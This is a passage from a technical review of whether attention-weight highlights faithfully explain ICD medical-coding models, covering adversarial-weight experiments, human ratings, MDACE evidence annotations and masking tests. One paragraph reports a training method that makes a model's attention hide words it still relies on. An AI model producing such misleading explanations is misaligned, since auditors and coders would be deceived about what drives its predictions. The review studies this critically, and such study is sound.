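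Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the 2019 study convincing, but later researchers contested it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which a range of attribution methods correlated little with one another. Low agreement between two methods doesn't show which is wrong, so it counts against attention only if the other method is nearly right.

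### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden vectors and output layer of a trained model fixed and changed the attention weights. They first shuffled each note's weights randomly among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured this difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets fall on entirely different words.

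"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports two experiments that change a trained model's attention weights. On most of the datasets, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. The second experiment searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same. It often found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the heavily weighted words originally included "waste". The adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01.

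In the diabetes task, the results differed by class. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. When it predicted no diabetes, the search found very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong indicators of diabetes, and that the prediction changes sharply if the weight moves off them. A note with no sign of diabetes has no such words, so moving the weight has little effect. They describe no similar exception for either class in the anemia task.

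They treat the diabetes-positive notes as an exception. Those notes may be the most relevant part of the experiment for ICD coding, because coding software shows highlights for notes of this kind. But diabetes is an easy case because it is common and the names of drugs such as insulin and metformin almost identify it. "Chronic anemia" is also a positive prediction, but it was not an exception.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

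Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weight can be on either "waste" or "was" without changing the output, the two words cannot both be responsible for that output, and highlighting either is misleading. They acknowledged that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for one prediction, with attention picking out one of them. In that case, they thought, the model should highlight them all.

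Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first false. In their view, an explanation need not be unique if it only has to be a plausible justification. If it has to identify the words that led the model to its prediction, they accept that requiring uniqueness makes sense and that alternative weights are a reason for caution.

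For a coder, it matters where the alternative weights fall. Suppose a note names pneumonia in the admission history and again in the discharge diagnosis. A highlight on either mention is fine, and retraining that moves it from one to the other misleads nobody. But if the model would give the same probability with its weight on "was", the weights are no evidence that a highlight on "pneumonia" is right, though it could be. Jain and Wallace searched for any weights far from the original ones and did not distinguish between these cases.

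Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report a stricter position held by a group of philosophers and language researchers. The group argues that if an explanation has to be causal, one must be able to change the attention and nothing else, which is impossible in a neural network. On that view, attention weights by definition cannot be explanations, and no experiment of this kind can show otherwise. Few of the researchers who ran such experiments used this standard.

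Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the component that computes them, and chose new weights for each note separately, so they never showed that any single model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention layer might assign the adversarial weights a low probability.

### An adversary that is a real model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they retrained the model with every weight fixed at the same value, so the output depended on a plain average of the hidden vectors. F1 fell from 77.5 to 70.6 on diabetes and from 93.8 to 89.9 on anemia. F1 barely changed on two news-sorting tasks, and they dropped those tasks because attention weights cannot explain much if the model performs about as well without them.

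They then trained eight copies of the normal model with different seeds. For notes without diabetes, the weights already varied almost arbitrarily from copy to copy, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace had found weights far from the original ones for those notes. This only partly defends attention, because the highlight on such a note then depends on the seed.

For their main test, they trained a second complete LSTM model to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. The training penalty was the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in weights, so a larger λ pushed the weights further from the first model's. The new model had to find one set of parameters that worked on every note. The table shows some of their results, with the distance between the two models' weights on the same scale from 0 to 0.69.

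| λ | Diabetes: distance | Diabetes: F1 | Anemia: distance | Anemia: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 77.9 | 0.06 | 93.6 |
| 0.0002 | 0.41 | 77.5 | 0.19 | 93.8 |
| 0.0005 | 0.49 | 75.9 | 0.48 | 94.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.65 | 69.0 | 0.58 | 93.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 64.3 | 0.69 | 87.2 |

Models can have substantially different weights and the same accuracy. The distance between the weights can reach about 0.41 on diabetes and 0.58 on anemia without lowering the score. Beyond that the score drops, and at the maximum distance both models are worse than the one with equal weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter separated the classes, the weights were again hardest to change on the notes with diabetes, where moving them quickly made the model less accurate at imitating the original predictions. They concluded that attention can be manipulated, as Jain and Wallace had said, but much less than the note-by-note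 search had suggested.

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and made it use fixed weights from another source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 40.4 | 87.3 |
| Learned by the simple network | 69.9 | 92.0 |
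| Taken from the trained LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 |
| Taken from the adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 |

On diabetes, the LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than any others, and the adversary's weights worked poorly. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the attention layer learns something about which words matter during normal training. On anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. They attributed this to the large share of chronic cases in the data and to a few highly predictive words that the adversary could not easily avoid.

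The diabetes comparison is weaker than it looks because the adversary in that row, with λ = 0.001, had an F1 of only 69.0, so its weights came from a worse model. On anemia, the adversary with the same λ remained accurate, and its weights also worked well. Neither clinical task therefore produced an accurate adversary whose weights worked poorly. On a film review task, however, the adversary performed as well as the original model, scoring 90.5, but its weights brought the simple network only to 70.0.

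Even a clear success would have shown only that the guide weights mark words in the notes that help predict diabetes. The LSTM could still have based its own prediction on other information in its hidden vectors.

### Erasing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors by their importance to the output. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes, and used no medical text.

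Serrano and Smith found that erasing the item with the largest weight usually had a greater effect than erasing a random one. But in more than 84% of the texts on every dataset, neither erasure changed the decision, although these models typically weighted no more than ten sentences. Serrano and Smith then erased items in order from highest weight to lowest until the decision changed. In models that weighted every word, they often had to erase a large fraction of the text.

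They also ranked the items by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, the texts in which this ranking changed the decision sooner than the attention ranking outnumbered those in which it did so later by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient times the weight often did slightly better still. In CAML or LAAT, the gradient for a code ranks positions in the same order as their values β · hₙ, so the product corresponds to the weight-times-value terms of the previous section. This is some evidence, though from other data, that a coding program would do better to rank by those terms than by the weights.

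The type of encoder made a large difference. Decisions changed latest in models with recurrent encoders, which can spread information over the whole text, and much sooner in models with convolutions that covered two neighbors on each side. With no encoder, ranking by attention was about as good as ranking by gradient. CAML's ten-word convolution is closer to the local models, while LAAT uses a recurrent encoder, an LSTM, so the most accurate coding models probably have the less informative weights.

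### Why moving the weights can change so little

Mohankumar and colleagues found a reason for the insensitivity in the hidden vectors. For each note, they averaged the cosine between each hidden vector and the vectors' mean. This average is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The LSTM's hidden vectors scored 0.61 on diabetes and 0.46 on anemia, while randomly oriented vectors would score 0.02. If the vectors are nearly alike, shuffling the weights barely changes their weighted average.

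They then penalized this similarity during training, and it fell to 0.08 on diabetes and 0.09 on anemia. Accuracy went from 92.3% to 92.0% on diabetes and from 88.5% to 90.1% on anemia. Shuffling the attention weights of the new models changed their outputs much more, and the weights' correlation with the gradient rose to 0.76 on diabetes and 0.72 on anemia. Training can thus make an LSTM's attention weights more informative with little loss of accuracy, at least on these tasks. The result also suggests that the 2019 experiments measured a property of LSTM encoders as much as a property of attention.

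Wen and colleagues repeated the adversary experiment of Wiegreffe and Pinter with their information measure. The adversary's weights differed considerably from the normal model's, but its large weights marked informative hidden vectors almost as reliably. The rank correlation fell by only 0.05 on diabetes and 0.02 on anemia. A long note may have several informative places, and the adversary may have picked others. Alternatively, its encoder may have stored the information in different places. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it ranks hidden vectors, not words. Highlighting words by their weights would be acceptable only under the first explanation.

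Training can also hide what a model relies on. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a training method that steers attention away from a chosen set of words. According to Bastings and Filippova, the resulting models put less weight on those words but demonstrably still rely on them. Someone who audits a coding product by the words it highlights would need to know how the vendor trained it.

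Five years later, Lopardo and colleagues judged that the debate had proved neither side right and that no theory settled it. This is partly because the experiments tested different things, and their findings can both hold for the same network. Jain and Wallace showed that the weights for one note can change without changing its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights across a whole model cannot change as freely without affecting its predictions.

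### From one attention pattern to thousands

Applying these results to coding models is an inference, because all of the tests used networks with one set of weights per text, whereas CAML has 8,922 sets per note, one for each code. A note-by-note search like Jain and Wallace's should still succeed about as easily, because the other codes do not restrict a code's weights.

The encoder may behave differently in ICD coding models, however. The diabetes model predicts the answer to one question, and training can spread that answer over hundreds of positions without making the predictions worse. CAML's encoder has 50 numbers per position for thousands of codes, so it cannot copy the evidence for every code to every position. Its hidden vectors may therefore have to remain more distinct, in which case moving a code's weights would change that code's probability more. PLM-ICD's vectors are much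 longer and leave more room for copying. Measuring the similarity of the hidden vectors in trained coding models would be a simple way to test this.

Attention weights may, however, be easier to change for rare codes. The diabetes model learned from 1,353 positive summaries, while thousands of MIMIC-III codes have fewer than ten training examples. A model-wide adversary has to meet its objective on every training note, but only a handful of those notes contain any evidence for a rare code. It could leave the shared encoder alone and change only that code's attention and output vectors. Many attention vectors probably fit the data equally well for such a code, and the one a model learns would depend largely on the random seed.

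Coders also often have to choose between closely related codes, such as those for two types of heart failure. The diabetes task provides little evidence about whether a highlight explains that choice, because the only alternative in that task is no diabetes. The anemia task is a better match, and its results are less favorable to attention because the adversary changed its attention weights greatly without losing accuracy.

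Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights can explain a model's predictions only if the model needs them, and there is some evidence on this from real coding models. HiLAT lost 8.9 points of micro-F1 when Liu and colleagues averaged its chunks equally, slightly more than the 6.9 points that the diabetes model lost with equal weights. But HiLAT lost almost nothing when they took the maximum instead, so learned weights are not the only way to select the important parts of a note. Bastings and Filippova mention a related objection to the whole dispute, that attention matters far less in classifying single texts than in tasks such as translation. HiLAT's large drop suggests that long discharge summaries are at least a partial exception.

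Direct tests on label-wise models have mostly changed the text and left the attention layer to recompute its weights. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* removes or keeps the most heavily weighted words for CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) reports that erasing the tokens highlighted by LAAT's attention layer lowered the probability of the most likely code. Such tests can show that the highlighted words matter, but not whether the model would have made the same prediction with its weight on other words, the question disputed in 2019.

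No published study appears to have shuffled the weights of a model trained on thousands of codes, or trained an adversary against one. Label-wise models would also allow researchers to give one code the weights of another, which is impossible in a model with a single attention pattern for all codes. If the probability of "systolic heart failure" stayed the same with the weights for "pneumonia", the text highlighted for heart failure would have little to do with that code in particular. The result could go either way in CAML and LAAT, but it is known in advance for PLM-CA, where codes with identical weights always get identical probabilities.

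## Human ratings and annotated evidence

Mullenbach and colleagues tested CAML's highlights by showing them to a physician rather than by running experiments of this kind. Later researchers asked professional coders to rate highlights, or to mark the evidence for each code themselves so that a program could compare their markings with the highlights.

### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random from the MIMIC-III test set in the full setting. For each code, four methods each chose a four-word snippet from the note. A physician saw the code, its title and the snippets with five words of context on either side, but not the names of the methods. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could also label a snippet "highly informative".

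| Method | Four words it chose | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | Largest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Code description | Most similar to the code's title, with rare words counting more | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Largest total of the words' coefficients for the code | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling CNN | Largest contribution to the code's score through max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

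It is unclear whether the snippets in the last column are also counted in the column before it. If they are not, attention and description matching each produced 68 acceptable snippets. If they are, attention produced 46 and description matching 48, so the two methods did about equally well either way.

The matching program compares the words of the note with the words of the title, without using CAML. It would choose the same snippet whether CAML had relied on that passage, on a drug name or on a stock phrase from one ward. Its snippets can explain CAML's predictions only by coincidence, yet the physician accepted as many of them as of CAML's. A high rating therefore can't show that a highlight is what the model relied on. A hospital that only wants to direct reviewers to a relevant passage could get much of the benefit from a text search.

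Attention has some advantage over the search. In about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set, no words in the note resembled the code's title. Mullenbach and colleagues left those pairs out, which they acknowledge was unfair to the other methods. If the physician had counted a missing snippet as a failure, the search's 48 would have dropped to about 42. Common words can also mislead the search. For "Foreign body in main bronchus", it chose a passage about medication "to help your body maintain your blood pressure", while attention found the mucus plug. But for "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", attention chose a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician rejected, while logistic regression found "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative.

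With 100 codes, a count of 46 has a margin of error of about ten either way, so the results cannot distinguish CAML from description matching or logistic regression. Because the physician rated CAML and the CNN on the same codes, CAML's ten-point lead would be statistically significant only if the two verdicts differed on about 26 codes or fewer. Mullenbach and colleagues do not report how many differed.

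A larger sample would not make up for having a single rater, because another physician might have accepted many more snippets or far fewer. The rater was also a physician rather than a coder, and someone with clinical training can see that a mucus plug blocks a bronchus without knowing whether the coding rules allow 934.1 for it.

### Professional coders and laypeople

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, ran a much larger study, with 3,813 predicted codes and two groups of raters. Two people without coding experience worked on the task full-time for two weeks, and six certified professional coders worked on it part-time for three weeks.

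Kim and colleagues used a transformer with label-wise attention, in which the attention vector for each code comes from the code's title. They compared snippets chosen by its attention weights with snippets chosen by distillation. For distillation, they trained a simple linear model for each code to reproduce the transformer's logit from the words in the note, ignoring their order, and took the words with the largest coefficients. Both methods chose four words and added five on each side, as in the 2018 study. The raters did not know which method had produced a snippet, and the order varied.

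| Rating | Attention, laypeople | Attention, coders | Distilled model, laypeople | Distilled model, coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly informative | 1,652 | 1,283 | 865 | 145 |
| Informative | 1,389 | 1,094 | 1,318 | 212 |
| Irrelevant | 772 | 1,436 | 1,630 | 3,456 |
| Share rated informative or better | 79.8% | 62.3% | 57.3% | 9.4% |

Professional coders found more than a third of the attention snippets irrelevant, while laypeople found only a fifth irrelevant. The gap was wider for the distilled model, with laypeople accepting more than half of its snippets and coders fewer than one in ten. Kim and colleagues think that people with little medical knowledge tend to accept text that only looks related. The two groups also disagreed about which snippets were good. Both gave the highly informative rating to only 39% of the attention snippets that received it from at least one group.

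This is a better basis than one physician's opinion for saying that attention highlights often look right to the people who would use them. It also shows how much the ratings depend on who gives them. The 62% is not comparable with the 46 or 68 out of 100 from the CAML study, because the models, raters and selection of codes all differ. Kim and colleagues included only codes that both the transformer and the distilled model had predicted, so the raters never saw codes that a model based on single words would miss. They relied on managers to keep ratings consistent within each group and do not report how often two coders agreed.

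Their sample question also shows that a coder may rate a snippet as informative because of the added context rather than the words with the most attention. For "Dental caries, unspecified", the four words with the most attention were "and right heart catheterization", which have nothing to do with teeth. But the added context happened to include "multiple dental extractions", so a coder could reasonably call the 14-word snippet informative.

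The rating sheet listed the code, its title and the snippet, but not the full note. A rater could judge whether the snippet fitted the code, but could not tell from the sheet if the clinical team had ruled out the diagnosis two paragraphs later.

### Papers that show selected examples

Many papers on explainable coding contain no human ratings, only a few highlighted notes. Feucht, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Description-based Label Attention Classifier for Explainable ICD-9 Classification*, initialize the code vectors from the words of the code descriptions and support their claim of explainability with one figure of highlights for three codes. *Structured Information Matters* compares its own model's highlights with PLM-ICD's for one code, "Arterial catheterization", and reports that PLM-ICD spreads its attention more evenly over the text.

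Dong and colleagues compared several models on one randomly chosen summary from the top-50 test set. HLAN gave a weight of 1.0 to "fib" in "a fib" for atrial fibrillation and to "chf" for heart failure, although the model had no definitions of the codes or abbreviations. It also highlighted "age" and "drugs", which the researchers considered too general to support a diagnosis. They found that the snippets from the max-pooling CNN changed from one training run to the next.

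Dong and colleagues then showed an experienced clinician a selection of codes that HLAN had predicted and the hospital had not billed. One was atrial fibrillation, for which the model highlighted that phrase in the discharge diagnosis, so the hospital had probably missed the code. In another case, the model predicted lung cancer for a patient with pancreatic cancer and highlighted "metastasis". In the training data, a form of that word appeared with "lung" in 661 summaries and with "pancreatic" in only 94, which may be how the model learned the wrong association. Highlights were useful here because they helped the researchers guess why the model went wrong. But the guess could still be wrong, and they did not test it, for instance by changing the word and running the model again.

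Liu and colleagues also reported some of HiLAT's failures. The model predicted acute respiratory failure and highlighted "dyspnea" (shortness of breath), which does not justify the code. It predicted severe sepsis from the phrase "possible septic physiology". For a tube-feeding procedure, the prediction was correct, but the highlighted passages were about other matters, such as pneumonia and taking the patient off the ventilator. Liu and colleagues concluded that the quality of such explanations still needed an objective evaluation.

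Selected examples can show that something happens, but not how often. One correct code with an irrelevant highlight shows that HiLAT's accuracy does not guarantee sensible highlights, but three good highlights are weak evidence of the quality of the thousands of unpublished ones.

### MDACE: evidence marked by professional coders

Researchers have to collect new ratings for every new model. For *MDACE* (MIMIC Documents Annotated with Code Evidence), Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) instead asked coders to mark the evidence in the notes once, so that researchers could score any model against the same annotations. It was the first public dataset of its kind. The hospital never recorded which text supported each code, and MDACE adds this information for a small part of MIMIC-III.

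Cheng and colleagues, most of whom worked at the coding-software company 3M Health Information Systems, hired two teams of two professional coders. One team did inpatient coding, which is used to bill for hospital stays. The other did professional-fee coding, which is used to bill for the work of individual doctors and follows different rules. All the patient records, or charts, came from the test set of the 2018 MIMIC-III split.

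| | Inpatient | Professional fee |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Documents | 604 | 588 |
| Distinct ICD-9 codes (and other billing codes for professional fees) | 918 | 652 |
| Evidence spans | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Average span, in tokens | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Average spans per code on a chart | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The last row reflects the instructions given to each team. Coders normally stop looking once they have enough evidence for a code, and the inpatient team worked this way, so a diagnosis that appears five times in a summary may be marked only once. The professional-fee team had to mark all the evidence it could find, which took so much longer that it finished only 52 charts.

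The coders worked in ICD-10, and a program converted their codes to ICD-9 using official tables. They coded each chart from scratch but could consult the codes that the hospital had billed. They confirmed only 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 inpatient codes (45%) and added 1,044 others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that coding rules had changed, and note that more than 37% of the charts lacked the operation reports needed to support procedure codes. More than half of these billed codes therefore have no marked evidence, so MDACE can't be used to score explanations for them.

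To measure how well the coders agreed, the two members of each team independently annotated the same three charts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the other team. After the coders discussed their differences and a supervisor decided the remaining cases, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. These later scores mainly reflect the discussion. A model has to match the coders' annotations without any discussion, so the earlier scores are closer to its situation.

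Much of the early disagreement was over where to mark the evidence. One coder marked "asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a doctor's note, and both were right about the code. The marks also contain mistakes that Cheng and colleagues could not fully remove. Some coders marked only "effusions" where the evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions", and the software could not join separate stretches of text into one piece of evidence.

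### Scoring a highlight against the marks

Suppose a note contains the sentence "Acute renal failure on admission, creatinine 3.1, renal failure resolved by day three." For the kidney failure code, the coder marks "Acute renal failure", while the model highlights "creatinine" and both occurrences of "renal".

Under the basic measure, token match, the first "renal" is a true positive, the second "renal" and "creatinine" are false positives, and "acute" and the first "failure" are false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 33.3. Under exact span match, which requires the highlight to start and end where the coder's mark does, the model scores 0.

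Suppose the model had highlighted only the second "renal failure". Any coder would accept this as evidence, but token match gives it 0 because the coder didn't mark that mention. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report position-independent scores, which count a highlighted word as correct if it matches a marked word anywhere in the text. This helps with repeated mentions, but it also wrongly matches "hr" for "hour" with "hr" for "heart rate".

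The results suggest that evidence the coders left unmarked has a large effect on measured precision. When the best model was run on all the documents that coders may use, its token precision on inpatient charts rose from 37.4 to 69.4 if a word counted as correct wherever the coder had marked it. Around half of the inpatient "errors" were apparently words that the coder had marked somewhere else. On the professional-fee charts, where the coders had tried to mark all the evidence, precision rose only from 32.6 to 41.0.

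### Training the weights toward the marked words

Cheng and colleagues also used the marks to train a model. They started with EffectiveCAN, a convolutional model with label-wise attention and more layers than CAML, and added a second penalty to the usual one for wrong codes:

L = L_codes + λ · KL(t, a)

Here a holds the attention weights for a code and t is the target derived from the coder's marks. The KL divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another:

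KL(t, a) = Σₙ tₙ ln(tₙ / aₙ)

In the "acute renal failure" example, suppose the target gives each of the three marked words a share of one third. If the model gives them weights of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05, the divergence is about 1.30. If training raises the weights to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25, it falls to about 0.23. The target is zero everywhere else, so the penalty shifts weight from the rest of the note to the marked words. Cheng and colleagues call this supervised attention. They had 181 marked inpatient charts and 47,719 unmarked summaries to train on.

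The models were tested on 61 inpatient discharge summaries, and each score is an average over three training runs. A program highlighted every token whose weight exceeded a threshold chosen on a separate set of marked charts.

| Model | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Position-independent token F1 | Exact span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 17.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| EffectiveCAN, ordinary attention | 40.1 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 47.7 | 25.3 |
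| EffectiveCAN, supervised attention | 40.5 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 56.8 | 27.8 |

Supervision raised token F1 by 6.8 points, nearly all from higher recall. The model highlighted more of what the coders had marked, but its highlights were no more precise. In one example, ordinary attention highlighted only "atrial", while supervised attention highlighted "atrial fibrillation". Micro-F1 on the codes was almost the same, at 58.5 against 58.4. Cheng and colleagues also tried two add-on layers that label each token as evidence or not, which scored slightly lower, with token F1 of 40.4 and 41.9.

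More marked charts would probably help further, since token F1 on the development set rose from 32.0 without marked charts to 33.2 with 121 and 36.8 with 242. In a sample of 50 outputs, the supervised model matched 30 of 33 single-word spans exactly but still matched only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted only "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease".

One of CAML's three training runs produced far better highlights than the other two. The standard deviation of CAML's token F1 was 12.0, compared with 0.6 for EffectiveCAN with ordinary attention. Two hospitals that trained CAML on the same data could therefore get highlights of very different quality. Three runs are too few to say how common this is, but the result fits the argument that the data only partly determine CAML's weights.

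Supervised attention makes highlights look more like a coder's marks, which is useful to a reviewer, but the model may still use different evidence from the coder. The new penalty applies only to the weights, so the encoder can still add information about a drug to the hidden vector at "pneumonia". As with the training method that hides a model's reliance on certain words, the weights fall partly where the trainer wanted them to.

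### How the marks compare with titles and highlights

*The Anatomy of Evidence* examines the MDACE marks before using them to judge models. One analysis helps explain the tie in the 2018 study. The researchers reduced the marked spans and the code titles to their basic word forms and calculated how much of each title appeared in the evidence for that code. The overlap was close to zero for most codes but almost complete for some, including "snoring" and "pericardial effusion". Searching for the title would find the evidence for these high-overlap codes without any machine learning. The researchers suggest handling them with simple rules and saving the larger models for the rest.

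Codes also differ in how many ways doctors express them. Evidence for high blood pressure (I10) appears 133 times but in only eight forms, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". Evidence for a history of nicotine dependence (Z87.891) appears 20 times in 19 forms. One of these is "in the distant past", which makes sense only with the nearby mention of smoking, which the coder left out of the span.

The inpatient and professional-fee teams both annotated 118 of the notes, which had 1,602 distinct codes, but only 331 of the codes were identical between the teams. The researchers had expected the inpatient evidence to be a subset of the more complete professional-fee evidence, but it was a strict subset in only 55 of those 331 cases. Different billing rules explain some of this. Still, a model cannot be expected to match either team perfectly when the two mark such different things in the same notes.

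The researchers then compared the inpatient marks with the highlights of two versions of PLM-CA, one trained with marked evidence and one without. The highlights came from multiplying each attention weight by a gradient-based score, which had done better than attention alone in earlier work by Edin and colleagues. The researchers picked the training run with the best explanations out of ten, so the results show these models at their best.

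The highlights were sorted by how close they came to the coder's marks. An exact match covers the same tokens as the coder's mark. A proximate match touches every marked stretch, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of one. A partial match touches at least one marked stretch but misses another or includes tokens more than ten tokens from any mark. These categories are closer to what a reviewer needs than F1, because someone who looks within ten tokens of the evidence will usually see it.

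The supervised model highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of the 586 cases, although exact matches were much rarer. The two models fell into the same category in 74% of cases, but the supervised one had more exact matches and fewer complete misses. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the misses meant the same as the text the coder had marked (46% for the supervised model and 53% for the other). This again suggests that models lose points for choosing a different mention.

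Some of the extra highlights were drugs, such as "acyclovir" alongside "shingles", and "ACE", for a class of blood-pressure drugs, alongside "hypertension". The researchers were unsure whether to count these as errors. A drug is weak evidence for a diagnosis because doctors prescribe most drugs for several conditions, but the highlight may correctly show that the model relied on it. Some models are designed to use such associations. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes With Knowledge Graphs*, Teng, Yang and colleagues (2020) derive the vector for each code from a graph that links diseases to their symptoms and to the drugs that treat them, and use it to compute attention. Scoring such a model against MDACE would penalize it for using knowledge that its designers deliberately included.

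Better highlights did not always come with more confident predictions. For the supervised model, the average probability of the code was 0.61 for exact matches, 0.69 for partial matches and 0.47 for misses. Across all 50 trained models, a model was more likely to miss a code when the highlight contained few words.

The paper advises developers to train on marked evidence if they need exact matches. Otherwise, a model trained without it may be good enough, though it still needs some marked notes to set the highlighting threshold. The paper also recommends removing repeated highlights if reviewers find them distracting, and coloring whole words, since a transformer may highlight only "pirin" in "aspirin". Text in capitals may need converting to lowercase, because the models missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the tokenizer had split into nine pieces.

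The paper's main recommendation for researchers is to report at least how many codes the model predicted wrongly. More than a third of the 586 cases are codes that the model failed to predict, but none are codes that it predicted wrongly, because coders marked no evidence for those to compare the highlights with. This gap is serious for a hospital, because a highlight for a wrong code might persuade a busy coder to accept it.

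### Agreement with coders and agreement with the model

If the patient in the invented pneumonia case from the start had really had the disease, a coder would have marked "pneumonia" as the evidence. An unfaithful highlight on that word would get a perfect score on MDACE, and a faithful highlight on the two antibiotics would get zero. Coders would probably also rate the highlight on the disease name higher. Human ratings and annotated evidence therefore measure only plausibility. This is also true when other explanations, such as a language model's written justification, are scored against the coders' marks.

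EffectiveCAN's ordinary attention used coders' marks only to set its threshold, yet it reached a token precision of 40%. With only a handful of marked words among some 1,500, that can't be luck. The model must have learned which words go with which codes, and it would be odd if it then ignored them. This is a fair reason to expect some faithfulness, but the title search also finds relevant words without using the model. The reasoning also does not apply to supervised attention, which was trained on the marks to place its weights.

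Plausibility is worth measuring for its own sake if it makes coders faster or more accurate, but the studies described here did not test whether it does. Kim and colleagues state that they did not compare coders working with and without the system on speed, staffing or accuracy. Their raters judged snippets one at a time, whereas a working coder has a few minutes to review a whole record and a list of suggested codes. A direct test would give coders full notes and suggested codes, some of them wrong, show highlights to half of the coders, and record the time taken and the number of wrong codes accepted. Highlights might save time but lead coders to accept more wrong codes.

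## Tests that mask the highlighted words

In a masking test, a program hides the words that an explanation ranks highest, runs the model on the altered note, and records how far the code's probability falls. If those words produced the prediction, the probability should fall a long way. The test needs no judgment from a coder or physician. Unlike the 2019 experiments, which changed attention weights inside a network, masking changes the text, so the encoder processes the note again without the hidden words. The result therefore measures the effect of the words, which are what a reviewer sees highlighted.

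### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard scores in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Edin and colleagues applied them to medical coding. Let p be the probability of a code on the full note. For comprehensiveness, the program replaces the k highest-ranked tokens with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and the model computes a new probability p₋ₖ. For sufficiency, the program masks everything except the k highest-ranked tokens, which gives p₊ₖ. Each score is an average relative fall:

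comprehensiveness = (1/K) Σₖ max(0, p − p₋ₖ) / p

sufficiency = (1/K) Σₖ max(0, p − p₊ₖ) / p

Here k runs from 1 to K, and a step that raises the probability counts as zero. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because hiding its top words removes the model's evidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should preserve the prediction. Edin and colleagues set K to 100. When they included every token in the note, comprehensiveness was near 1 and sufficiency near 0, which made differences hard to see.

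In the invented pneumonia case from the start, the model gave the code a probability of 0.91 because of two antibiotics. Suppose one explanation ranks "pneumonia", "concern" and "for" highest, and another ranks "ceftriaxone", "azithromycin" and "pneumonia" highest. With K = 3, the probabilities might be:

| Explanation and test | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease name first, top k masked | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Comprehensiveness 0.03 |
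| Disease name first, only top k kept | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | Sufficiency 0.89 |
| Drug names first, top k masked | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Comprehensiveness 0.73 |
| Drug names first, only top k kept | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Sufficiency 0.28 |

The drug names do better than the disease name on both tests, although a coder would find the disease name more convincing. The two scores detect different errors in a ranking. Comprehensiveness falls when irrelevant tokens are near the top, and sufficiency rises when important tokens are far down.

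### Attention, gradients and their product

According to Edin and colleagues, earlier work on explainable coding had neither tested faithfulness nor compared attention with established alternatives. They trained PLM-CA, their modified PLM-ICD, on the MIMIC-III training summaries and the 181 MDACE training summaries. They repeated the training with ten seeds and tested on the 61 MDACE test summaries, where coders had marked the evidence. They compared these scores for each token:

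- Attention is the weight from the final layer.
- Attention rollout combines the weights from all the encoder's layers with those of the final one.
- Attention times its gradient multiplies each weight by how strongly the output responds to that weight.
- Input times gradient multiplies a token's embedding, entry by entry, by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and takes the length of the result.
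- Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path of inputs, as in the experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues.
- DeepLIFT compares the value of every unit in the network with its value on a baseline input, and passes the differences back to the tokens.
- AttInGrad, their own method, multiplies the attention weight by the input-times-gradient score.

They devised AttInGrad after noticing that attention and gradients both made mistakes, but rarely the same ones. For token n the score is

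αₙ · ‖xₙ ⊙ ∂f/∂xₙ‖

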